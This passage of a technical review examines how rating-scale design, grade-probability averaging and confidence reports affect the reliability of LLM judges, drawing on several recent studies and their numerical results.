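The LLMs had a high overall ICC but agreed only weakly on open-ended tasks. On the 0–5 scale, their ICC was 0.97 for sentence similarity but only 0.63 for chatbot answers from MT-Bench and 0.57 for summaries. The 12 people reached 0.90 for the chatbot answers and 0.93 for the summaries. The human panel's larger size raised its ICC, but by the formula above, six people would still have reached about 0.82 and 0.87.

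Pooling the tasks hides the problem because the ICC depends on how different the items are. If the variance between items is 4 and the variance from disagreement is 1, a single rater's ICC is 0.8. If the variance between items is 1, the same amount of disagreement gives an ICC of 0.5. On MT-Bench, the human and LLM averages differed by 8.5% of the scale, the smallest gap of the six tasks, but the ICC between them was only 0.52.

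Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores across scales. The average ICC was 0.96 for moral choices and 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of the difference between scales would probably also appear between two runs on the same scale.

### Finer steps

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Paid participants rated the sentences from 1 to 7, with 10 ratings per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. The models used four scales: whole numbers from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3 and from 0 to 100, and decimals from 0 to 1. Combining the ten models, four scales and three levels of prompt detail gave 120 judges per task. The researchers converted all scores to the 1–7 scale.

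They report bias and mean absolute error. Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Mean absolute error is the average size of those differences, regardless of direction. Suppose people give four sentences averages of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A judge that answers 3, 4, 5 and 6 puts the sentences in the right order, but its bias and mean absolute error are both 1. A judge that answers 3, 3, 4 and 4 has no bias and a mean absolute error of 0.5, but it gives the first two sentences the same score, and likewise the last two.

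The two finer scales, 0–1 and 0–100, had a lower average bias (ignoring its sign) than the two seven-point scales, 0.08 points compared with 0.15, and a lower mean absolute error, 0.44 compared with 0.55.

Rounding accounts for part of the second difference. An average of 15 human ratings can be 4.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers cannot match. If a judge's errors follow a bell curve, rounding its scores to whole points would raise a mean absolute error of 0.44 to about 0.50, and that increase is half of the observed difference.

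The difference in bias comes largely from judges that scored toxicity from −3 to 3, whose ratings were 0.31 points too high on average. This is one of four combinations of a seven-point scale and a task, so the average bias of the other three can be at most about 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the finer scales. An ordinary 1–7 scale may therefore be hardly more biased than a 0–100 scale.

The scale also affected which model looked like the best judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but eighth to tenth on the 0–100 scale. Most judges rated sentiment very close to how humans did, so small differences can cause large changes in rank. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining judges instead of looking for the best one. They found that averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35–37%.

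### Scales with negative numbers

Sentiment runs from negative to positive with a neutral point in between, whereas toxicity starts at none and only increases. A scale from −3 to 3 suggests that 0 is neutral, so a judge may give an inoffensive comment a 0, even though −3 is meant to be the lowest level of toxicity. That 0 becomes a 4 after conversion to the 1–7 scale.

This explanation fits the results. With the −3 to 3 scale excluded, switching scales changed toxicity judges' bias by only 0.07 points on average. The error also shrank when the prompt explained what each score meant.

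*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) found the same pattern in five models. When the models could give online comments any number on the scale, they put 47–52% of the comments in the top third if the scale included negative numbers, and 12–22% if it didn't. For example, a judge that starts counting from 0 might give a mildly rude comment a 2 on both a scale from 0 to 10, where 2 is in the bottom third, and a scale from −5 to 5, where it is in the top third.

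People react to negative numbers too. As Jo and colleagues recount, Schwarz and colleagues reported in 1991 that respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when its numbers ran from −5 to 5 than when they ran from 0 to 10, although both scales had the same wording at their ends. People took the negative numbers to mean that the opposite quality was present, not just that the quality in question was absent. A 2007 study by Tourangeau and colleagues found a similar shift towards the positive end when a seven-point scale ran from −3 to 3 instead of from 1 to 7.

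Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities such as toxicity, with the lowest number meaning the quality is absent. Their human labels don't support this advice on their own, because they put 43% of the comments in the top third, which is closer to the share on the scales with negative numbers. But those labels measure the share of people who called a comment toxic, so a comment that everyone finds mildly toxic gets the highest value. Participants in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study rated how toxic each sentence was, so their ratings are a better comparison.

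### Changing one feature of the scale

Jo and colleagues tested 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers, and allowed either whole numbers only or any number in the range. The models scored the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 comments.

To compare a score $r$ from a scale running from $a$ to $b$ with scores from other scales, the researchers converted it to

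$$z = \frac{r-a}{b-a},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in one feature. Numerical sensitivity is the average change in $z$ for the same text. Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts that move to a different third of the range, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

| What changed | Average change in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
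| Whole numbers or any number | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Each of these changes alone shifted scores by about a tenth of the range and moved about a fifth of the texts into a different category. Toxicity was the most sensitive task, with 29–40% of texts changing category, compared with 13–15% for political leaning and 8–10% for sentiment.

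Even a perfectly consistent judge would score some texts differently when the scale changes. On a three-point scale, $z$ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the texts are evenly spread, rounding to the nearest of these values changes each score by 0.125 on average, compared with a measured change of 0.146 between allowing only whole numbers and allowing any number on three-point scales. Rounding can also move texts between categories. The middle grade covers half of the range on a three-point scale and a quarter on a five-point scale, so switching between them would put 25% of evenly spread texts in another category.

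Rounding explains much less on the 21-point scales, where it would move scores by about 0.01 but the measured change was 0.078. It also can't explain the effect of negative numbers, because scales of 1 to 5 and −2 to 2 have the same number of steps. Some of the remaining change may be random, since the models sampled their answers.

Detailed instructions did not reduce these effects. Jo and colleagues gave the models rubrics that broke each quality into parts, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity, but the sensitivities stayed within 0.007 of those without a rubric. Such a rubric lists what to look for, but doesn't define how much toxicity deserves a 2 or a 3. More reasoning before the score helped only a little. For the three models tested at several reasoning levels, the share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for negative numbers and 1.1 percentage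 points for whole numbers, and did not fall when the number of points on the scale changed.

### Three, five and seven points

Choi and colleagues compared scale lengths in a smaller experiment, using the threshold model that estimates an answer's quality $\theta$ from a judge's grades. Seven LLM judges rated dialogue replies for naturalness, coherence and engagingness on the original three-point scale and on five- and seven-point scales. Each judge received four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

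The measure that responded to the scale was marginal reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the estimated qualities}}{\text{variance of the estimated qualities} + \text{average uncertainty of each estimate}}.$$

If the estimates for different replies have a variance of 0.8 and each estimate has an uncertainty of 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.8. Across the judges and the three qualities, $\rho$ averaged 0.80 on the three-point scale and 0.93 on both the five-point and seven-point scales. Going from five to seven points raised it for some judges and lowered it for others. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's reliability for naturalness fell from 0.94 to 0.81.

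The second measure, prompt consistency, is based on how much estimated quality varies among replies given the same grade. Choi and colleagues calculated this spread for each of four versions of the prompt, then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their average. They consider a value below 0.10 acceptable. Longer scales did not reliably improve consistency. For GPT-4o's coherence ratings, the value was 0.14 with three points, 0.09 with five and 0.31 with seven.

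The judges separated replies more consistently with five points than with three, which fits with studies of people that support using more than a few grades. This doesn't show that the judges separated the replies correctly, since a judge that always preferred longer replies could have a reliability close to 1. The study compared judges with people elsewhere, but not for the different scale lengths.

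### Why the recommendations differ

| Study | What it compared | Main criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0–5, 0–10, 0–100, with fractions | Agreement with people | 0–5 narrowly best |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1, 0–100 | Distance from human averages | 0–1 and 0–100 best |
| Jo and colleagues | 16 scales | Stability when the scale changes | No scale is safe; avoid negative numbers for toxicity |
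| Choi and colleagues | 3, 5 and 7 points | Reliability across small changes to the prompt | 5 better than 3; 7 adds little |

Closeness to human ratings, repeatability and stability across scales are different goals. A judge that always gives the middle grade is repeatable and stable across scales, but its grades don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. A judge that always scores one point too high is repeatable and ranks answers correctly, but its average score is too high.

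The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues' 0–5 scale allowed fractions, so it was a fine-grained scale with a short range, like the 0–1 scale that did well in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. Neither result supports using only the six whole numbers from 0 to 5. The studies disagree only about whether 0–100 is slightly worse than a short range with decimals, and the evidence on that is weak.

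Even within one study, the best scale can depend on the form of the human labels. Jo and colleagues compared models' political leaning scores with three labels, left, centre and right. Agreement was highest on three-point scales, which match the number of labels, at 0.58 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.48 with 21 whole-number points. For sentiment, they checked whether the models ranked reviews in the same order as the average human ratings. Three-point whole-number scales, which leave many ties in a ranking, did worst, with correlations of 0.87–0.90 compared with up to 0.95 on other scales.

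The choice of scale should therefore depend on how the scores will be used. An evaluator reporting how toxic a chatbot is on average needs low bias, and should compare a sample of the judge's scores with human ratings on the same scale. For an evaluator picking the better of two answers, ties are a problem but a constant bias is not. In both cases, repeating the analysis on a second scale, as Jo and colleagues recommend, shows whether the conclusion depends on the scale.

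### The average of all possible grades

A longer scale is one way to get finer scores from an LLM judge. Another is to keep the scale and use the probabilities the model assigns to all the grades before it prints one. Usually the evaluator keeps only the printed grade, which is the most likely one (the mode) if the model isn't sampling at random. The mean uses them all:

$$\text{mean} = \sum_k k \, P(\text{grade} = k).$$

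Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely grade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |
| Answer B | 5% | 60% | 35% | 4 | 4.3 |

Both answers get a 4, so the printed grades don't show which is better. B has the higher mean because the judge was close to giving A a 3 and B a 5.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean of the judgment distribution was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, scored two answers together, or chose the better of two, each with and without written reasoning. The test pairs came from RewardBench and MT-Bench, with the MT-Bench pairs limited to those on which all the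 human raters agreed. A tie counted as half right.

GPT-4o gained most from the mean when it scored answers one at a time. When it gave no written reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% with single scores, but only from 89.7% to 90.5% when it chose directly between two answers. Llama-3.1-8B gained a lot both ways, rising from 72.2% to 79.3% with single scores and from 58.9% to 68.6% with direct choices.

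Breaking ties explains nearly all of the gain from single scores. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the better answer on 72% of those. A tie counts as 50% accuracy, so the mean gains 22 points on tied pairs, which should raise overall accuracy by about $0.17 \times 22 = 3.7$ percentage points, close to the actual 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, compared with an actual gain of 7.1. On pairs that did not tie, the mean and the most likely grade were about equally accurate.

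Two answers can also have the same mean grade when a judge puts all its probability on 4 for one and splits it evenly between 3 and 5 for the other. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried a risk-averse score that subtracts from the mean a measure of how far the grades might fall below it. This leaves the first answer at 4 and lowers the second to 3.3. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

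### Finer scales and written reasoning

Means also change less than printed grades when the scale changes. Suppose a judge gives 7 out of 10 a 60% probability and 8 out of 10 a 40% probability. On a 100-point scale, it might spread the 60% evenly over the ten grades from 66 to 75 but keep the 40% on 80. The most likely grade then jumps from 7 out of 10 to 80 out of 100, while the mean barely moves relative to the scale, from 7.4 out of 10 to 74.3 out of 100. When Wang, Zhang and Choi switched from 9 grades to 99, choices based on the mode (the most likely grade) changed more than those of any other method.

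The extra grades did not make the judges more accurate when the researchers used the mean grade. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.7%, and Llama's stayed at 79.3%. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs instead of 17%. One reason is that models give round numbers more probability. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 3.6% each, but the numbers next to them only 0.2% each. Judges may therefore use far fewer than 99 grades in practice.

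Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before grading can remove much of the information in the grade probabilities. Without that reasoning, a judge may split the probability between 3 and 4. After writing that an error is minor, it may put nearly all the probability on 4, although it could have called the same error serious. In GPT-4o's single scores on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the grade probabilities averaged 10% of the scale without written reasoning and 4% with it.

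Leaving out the reasoning raised the four judges' average accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 percentage points with the mean and 1.4 points with the mode. Nearly all of the improvement came from the three small models. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, and on MT-Bench it lost 0.4. The experiment shows that the probabilities after an explanation can make a judge look more certain than it is. It does not show that reasoning is bad for judges in general, because it used one reasoning prompt per setting and did not average over several explanations.

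### TrustJudge and hidden probabilities

TrustJudge, the method from Wang and colleagues that reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons, combines the mean with a 100-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the full method cut the share of conflicting pairs from 23.3% to 14.9%. The mean alone cut it to 17.1%, and the 100-point scale alone cut it to 17.9%.

TrustJudge also rescales the probabilities of the grades so that they add up to 1. Otherwise, an answer can lose points because the judge gives some probability to words instead of numbers. If a judge gives 90% probability to a 4 and 10% to words, the unscaled sum is 3.6 instead of 4. An older method without this step had conflicts on 15.8% of pairs, so most of the improvement comes from averaging, not rescaling.

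TrustJudge reduced conflicts but did not make scores much better. Wang and colleagues checked how often its score was closer than the ordinary grade to a reference score that people had verified. Across four judges, TrustJudge's score was closer 45–57% of the time on the five-point scale and 52–56% on the 100-point scale. A result of 50% would mean no difference between the two methods.

TrustJudge handles pairwise comparisons similarly. When the verdict changes with the order of the two answers, it adds up each answer's probabilities from both orders instead of recording a tie. If the judge favours A by 90% to 10% in one order and B by 60% to 40% in the other, A wins by 1.3 to 0.7. With Llama-3.1-70B, the share of five-answer sets with contradictory verdicts, such as a cycle, fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Accuracy rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

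Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose preference pairs for training two small chatbots. Compared with training on five-point grades, the win rate rose from 19.1% to 20.5% for one chatbot and from 16.8% to 18.5% for the other. The test corrects for answer length and has 805 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of more than one percentage point.

All of these methods need the model's token probabilities, which a provider may hide or return only in part. When Wang, Zhang and Choi ran their experiments, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. That is enough for a scale with 9 grades, but with 99 grades some of the probability falls outside the list.

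If a provider returns only text, an evaluator can ask for the same grade several times at a temperature above zero and average the results. In the example with means of 3.7 and 4.3, a single draw for each answer would put B ahead 54% of the time, put A ahead 6% of the time and produce a tie 40% of the time. Averaging ten draws for each answer would estimate the gap of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.25. This takes ten times as many calls, but it also works for a judge that reasons before grading, because each draw can follow a different line of reasoning.

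## Confidence reported separately from the verdict

When a provider hides a judge's token probabilities, an evaluator can still ask the judge how sure it is. The reply helps only if it tends to differ between right and wrong verdicts. In the constructed example with four impressions, the rater is right on 89% of the verdicts marked "sure" and 73% of those marked "unsure", so a developer could accept the "sure" verdicts and check the rest.

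A confidence report adds most to a forced choice, which records only which way the rater leans. It adds less to a fine-grained grade, because a 9 out of 10 already shows that the rater puts the answer well above the pass mark. Even then, a confidence report can distinguish a rater who is sure that an answer deserves a 5 from one who gives a 5 because they can't check the facts.

### Calibration and ranking

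Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that prove right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between each bin's accuracy and its confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. If the rater in the example reports 90% confidence for "sure" and 70% for "unsure", the ECE is 0.02. If the same rater reports 100% and 90%, it rises to 0.145.

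AUROC, the area under the ROC curve used in detection experiments, measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The rater in the example scores 0.625 with either set of numbers, because both sets rank the verdicts in the same order. A rater who always reports 80% and is right 80% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, because constant confidence doesn't help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means wrong verdicts tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

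Poor calibration is easier to repair than a failure to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. An evaluator with a sample of labelled items can find out that verdicts reported with "100%" confidence are right 89% of the time, and convert the reports accordingly. Conversion doesn't help if right and wrong verdicts get the same confidence reports.

### Allowing for skill at the task

A strong judge can have a higher AUROC than a weak one without being any better at assessing its own verdicts. For example, an unbiased observer in a yes/no detection task might have confidence that perfectly tracks how far each impression lies from the criterion. With a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1, this observer is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66. With a $d'$ of 2, accuracy rises to 84% and the AUROC to 0.80, although confidence is ideal in both cases.

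Psychologists therefore use meta-$d'$. *Contested science* defines it as the $d'$ that would produce the observed confidence data if the person's confidence were ideal and their bias towards one answer stayed the same. An observer with a $d'$ of 2 whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.66 has a meta-$d'$ of about 1, so the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ is 0.5. *Absence without leave or leave without absence* explains that a ratio of 1 means the confidence report uses all the information behind the answer. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that the simpler and more common method of correlating confidence with accuracy gives results that depend on response biases.

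### Models that report 90, 95 or 100

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The questions were 1,000 multiple-choice items from MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 817 items from TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions). On the standard scale, 0 meant no confidence and 100 meant absolute certainty.

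| Model | Most common report | Share of all reports | Right when giving it | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 68% |

Each model's three most common confidence values made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini reported absolute certainty on two-thirds of the questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those. Each model was only slightly more accurate when it reported its most common value than it was overall.

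The paper's AUROC figures are inconsistent with this table. The accuracy figures imply that Gemini reported a confidence of 100 for roughly 60–65% of its wrong answers. No right answer can have a higher confidence than those, so the AUROC cannot be much above 0.6, but the paper gives 0.79. Qwen3-30B's figures conflict in the same way, so some of the published numbers must be wrong.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale, adding an older Llama model for this comparison. The table averages the seven models.

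| Scale | Meta-$d'$ | Ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, and Dai and Wang recommend it as an alternative to 0–100.

### A problem with the measure

Normally $d'$ comes from a person's answers and meta-$d'$ from their confidence, so the ratio compares two sources of data. Dai and Wang calculate both from the confidence reports. In each case they choose a threshold $t$ and take

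$$z\bigl(P(\text{confidence} > t \mid \text{right})\bigr) - z\bigl(P(\text{confidence} > t \mid \text{wrong})\bigr),$$

where $z$ is the same function as in the usual formula for $d'$. Only the thresholds can differ, so the ratio compares two points on the same ROC curve. Suppose a model's confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, with averages only 0.2 standard deviations apart. Both measures are then 0.2 at any threshold. The ratio is a perfect 1, although the AUROC is just 0.56.

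The comparison between scales also depends on the thresholds for meta-$d'$, which are 0.9 and 0.95 after reports are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A report of 95 out of 100 is above the 0.9 threshold, but on the 0–10 scale only a 10 is. The study also tried a scale from 60 to 100, on which the ratio for GPT-5.2 fell from 0.92 to 0.69. A report of 95 on that scale converts to 0.875, which is below both thresholds, so some of the drop could occur even if the model gave the same numbers as before.

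ECE does not have these faults, and it is also best on the 0–20 scale for all six main models. But much of that advantage depends on how the bins are drawn. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, switching from 0–100 to 0–20 lowers the ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. The result for Llama 4 Maverick is similar. An AUROC for each scale would be a better test, but the paper does not report any.

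The 0–20 scale made the confidence reports more varied. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, and the share that were multiples of five fell from 94% to 61%. It is still unclear whether the extra variety tracks correctness.

These models were also rating their own answers to exam questions, not their verdicts on other outputs. The preference for round numbers probably carries over to verdicts, since GPT-4o showed it when grading answers on a scale with 99 grades. The advantage of the 0–20 scale might not carry over and would need testing. A judge's verdict is often "right" only because most human raters share it, so to report confidence accurately, the judge also has to predict where people disagree.

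### Judges are sure whether or not they are right

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 49.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39 percentage points. Measuring confidence by agreement among ten repeated verdicts, or by token probabilities, gave larger errors of 47 and 45 points, respectively.

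If a judge is overconfident at every level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. For 13 of the 14 models, that sum is between 82% and 95%, while their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. The judges therefore seem to have been about equally confident regardless of their accuracy, and most of the differences in ECE reflect differences in accuracy. The lowest accuracies are suspicious, because guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The scoring may have counted ties or inconsistent verdicts as errors, which would make the judges look more overconfident than they were.

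Stated confidence can also fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and this is harder to correct than overconfidence. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had three models choose between chatbot answers and between summaries, and compared the verdicts with human preferences. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.49 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest of the three, scored 0.55 on both tasks, so its stated confidence hardly helped to find its mistakes. Its token probabilities did better, at 0.64 for chatbot answers and 0.73 for summaries.

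### Token probabilities and written reasoning

Token probabilities can fail too. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) studied judges that check claims against a source document, write an analysis and then give a verdict in a fixed data format. On public test sets, GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdict a probability above 0.999 on more than 99% of items. Its analysis had presumably determined the verdict before it printed "yes" or "no", much as written reasoning narrowed the grade probabilities in the experiments on number scales.

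For three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC of the token probabilities ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. If this pattern is consistent, the probabilities are still informative because they can be reversed. For the largest Qwen model on a set of news summaries, reversing them would raise the AUROC from 0.325 to 0.675.

Qi and colleagues instead look for doubt in the judge's written analysis. VERDI, their method, measures three things:

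- the share of reasoning steps that agree with the final verdict
- how one-sided the results for the individual claims are
- how much of the quoted evidence actually appears in the source.

A small statistical model combines these with simple features such as the length of the analysis and the number of hedging words. With GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC was 0.72 on news summaries, 0.74 on general facts and 0.91 on scientific claims. With the Qwen models, it was 0.56–0.70. On news summaries, the largest Qwen model scored 0.637, below the 0.675 from reversing its token probabilities. VERDI was also trained on labelled verdicts, an advantage the raw probabilities lacked.

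The method can assign low confidence to a clear verdict when the evidence is mixed. Suppose an output fails if it contains any fabricated claim, and the judge finds nine supported claims and one fabricated one. The output clearly fails, but nine of the ten reasoning steps favor a pass. The method also misses errors when the reasoning is consistent but mistaken. In 59% of the judge's errors on the general facts, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict.

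On data from Indeed, the job-search company where Qi and colleagues work, how well the confidence measures performed depended heavily on the question. GPT-4.1-mini checked texts written by other models. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91 for whether a text made any claims about the job seeker, but only 0.72 for whether the claims were accurate, where VERDI reached 0.83. Stated confidence did best only for detecting exaggerated promises, at 0.74, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities and 0.46 for VERDI.

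### A confidence report that worked

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026), GPT-5 read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. It could not declare a tie, but it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Two people judged each of 100 of these three-story sets in the same way.

GPT-5 chose the highest confidence for 69 of the 100 sets and agreed with the annotators on 92.8% of those, compared with 81% overall. So it agreed on only about 55% of the other 31, which is close to chance. If we treat agreement as correct and distinguish only between a confidence of 5 and anything lower, the AUROC is about 0.76.

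Neither GPT-5 nor the annotators ever chose a 1, the rating for two stories equally close to the reference. Someone who has just had to pick one story may be reluctant to say the choice was arbitrary. The scale also partly measured preference strength, because a 5 meant that one story was clearly or concretely more similar to the reference. That may have helped here, since large differences are usually easier to judge correctly than small ones.

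D K and Hatzel then kept only verdicts with a confidence of 5 when they compared stories by people and by different models. This filter removes many mistakes but also favours easy comparisons. People agreed least when both candidate stories came from models other than the source of the reference, so the filter probably removes many of those sets. The main finding, that models' stories resemble one another more than people's stories do, also held without the filter.

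### Confident errors that judges share

Confidence can fail on one kind of text even if it works on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and a confidence score but write no text. The AUROC of Jev's confidence was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six sets of graded ratings, but 0.49 on a seventh set, essays by learners of English, where 0.5 is chance level. The other model, Perplexity's Decider, scored 0.60–0.78 on the six sets and 0.52 on the essays.

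The threshold model suggests why Jev's confidence failed on the essays. Human raters gave 36% of their essay grades at the top two levels, while Jev gave at most about 4% of its grades there. Jev's confidence can reflect how far an essay is from its own thresholds, but not whether those thresholds match the raters'. If an essay falls well within Jev's range for a 3, Jev gives it a confident 3 even if the raters would give it a 4. This explanation fits Decider less well, because Decider used the top levels more often and matched the raters' grades far better.

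*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests cascades, which pass a cheap judge's doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge. A cascade can be more accurate than the stronger judge alone only if some of the verdicts the cheap judge keeps are right where the stronger judge would be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and checked what three LLM judges had answered. The LLMs gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. No cascade starting from Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. The main benefit was lower cost. On seven of nine sets, a cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost.

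Some of the shared errors may be reasonable grades that differ from the official one. Of the 72 confident shared errors on sets with several raters per item, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues also let a cascade give no verdict if even its strongest judge is unsure. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and the method looks for a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that

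$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, which allows for an unlucky sample of labelled data.

The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts how often the judge's accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It stops before that limit exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose we want 90% agreement and set $\delta$ to 10%. If a threshold accepts 200 of the labelled items, up to 14 verdicts (7%) may disagree. If it accepts 50, only one verdict may disagree. Choosing the threshold with 10% disagreement in the sample would ignore sampling error, and the true rate would often be higher.

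The method can use several judges, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, with a threshold for each. In the main test, Mistral-7B judged each pair of summaries first, followed if necessary by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. The researchers split the data at random 1,000 times, each time using 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds.

| Method, with a target of 90% agreement | Pairs that got a verdict | Runs that met the target |
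|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepted if its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold that just met the target in the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges with guaranteed thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The guaranteed thresholds met the target almost twice as often as the simple sample threshold, while excluding only two percentage points more of the pairs. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time, the method met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of runs and gave verdicts on 63% of pairs.

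The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor, but then few pairs get a verdict. Jung and colleagues therefore replaced stated confidence with "simulated annotators". They prompted the judge five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's preferences, and averaged its probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on chatbot answers, this raised AUROC from 0.64 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.72 and cut the ECE from 0.22 to 0.10. Giving the examples random labels produced 0.71 and 0.11, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real annotators. The five prompts made the Arena cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With a single prompt, the cascade cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 once and still gave verdicts on 61% of pairs.

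The small gains that Rao and Callison-Burch found are consistent with this result, because their cascades had to rate every item. Jung and colleagues' method raises agreement largely by leaving out hard pairs. People agreed with one another on 90% of the pairs that got a verdict and 82% of those that did not. A leaderboard that used only the accepted pairs would therefore lose many close comparisons, much as it would if it dropped ties. The guarantee covers only average agreement over the accepted pairs, so agreement could be 95% on coding questions and 75% on poems. It also assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones, although the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time when the new answers came from different chatbots.

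Telling a model the penalty for mistakes and letting it decide when to abstain requires no labelled data, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering questions themselves almost never abstained, however large the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10 points and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure ($10/11$). When the researchers applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence, scores on a very hard exam improved for all ten models but stayed below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. Applying the threshold outside the model therefore makes sense, but it will be too lenient for an overconfident model if stated confidence is taken at face value.

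### Asking people for probabilities

Human annotators can also report probabilities instead of a single label. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, explain that a forced label can hide annotators' uncertainty. If every annotator is 51% sure that an image shows a truck and 49% sure that it shows a car, they will all choose "truck", and adding more annotators would not reveal the doubt.

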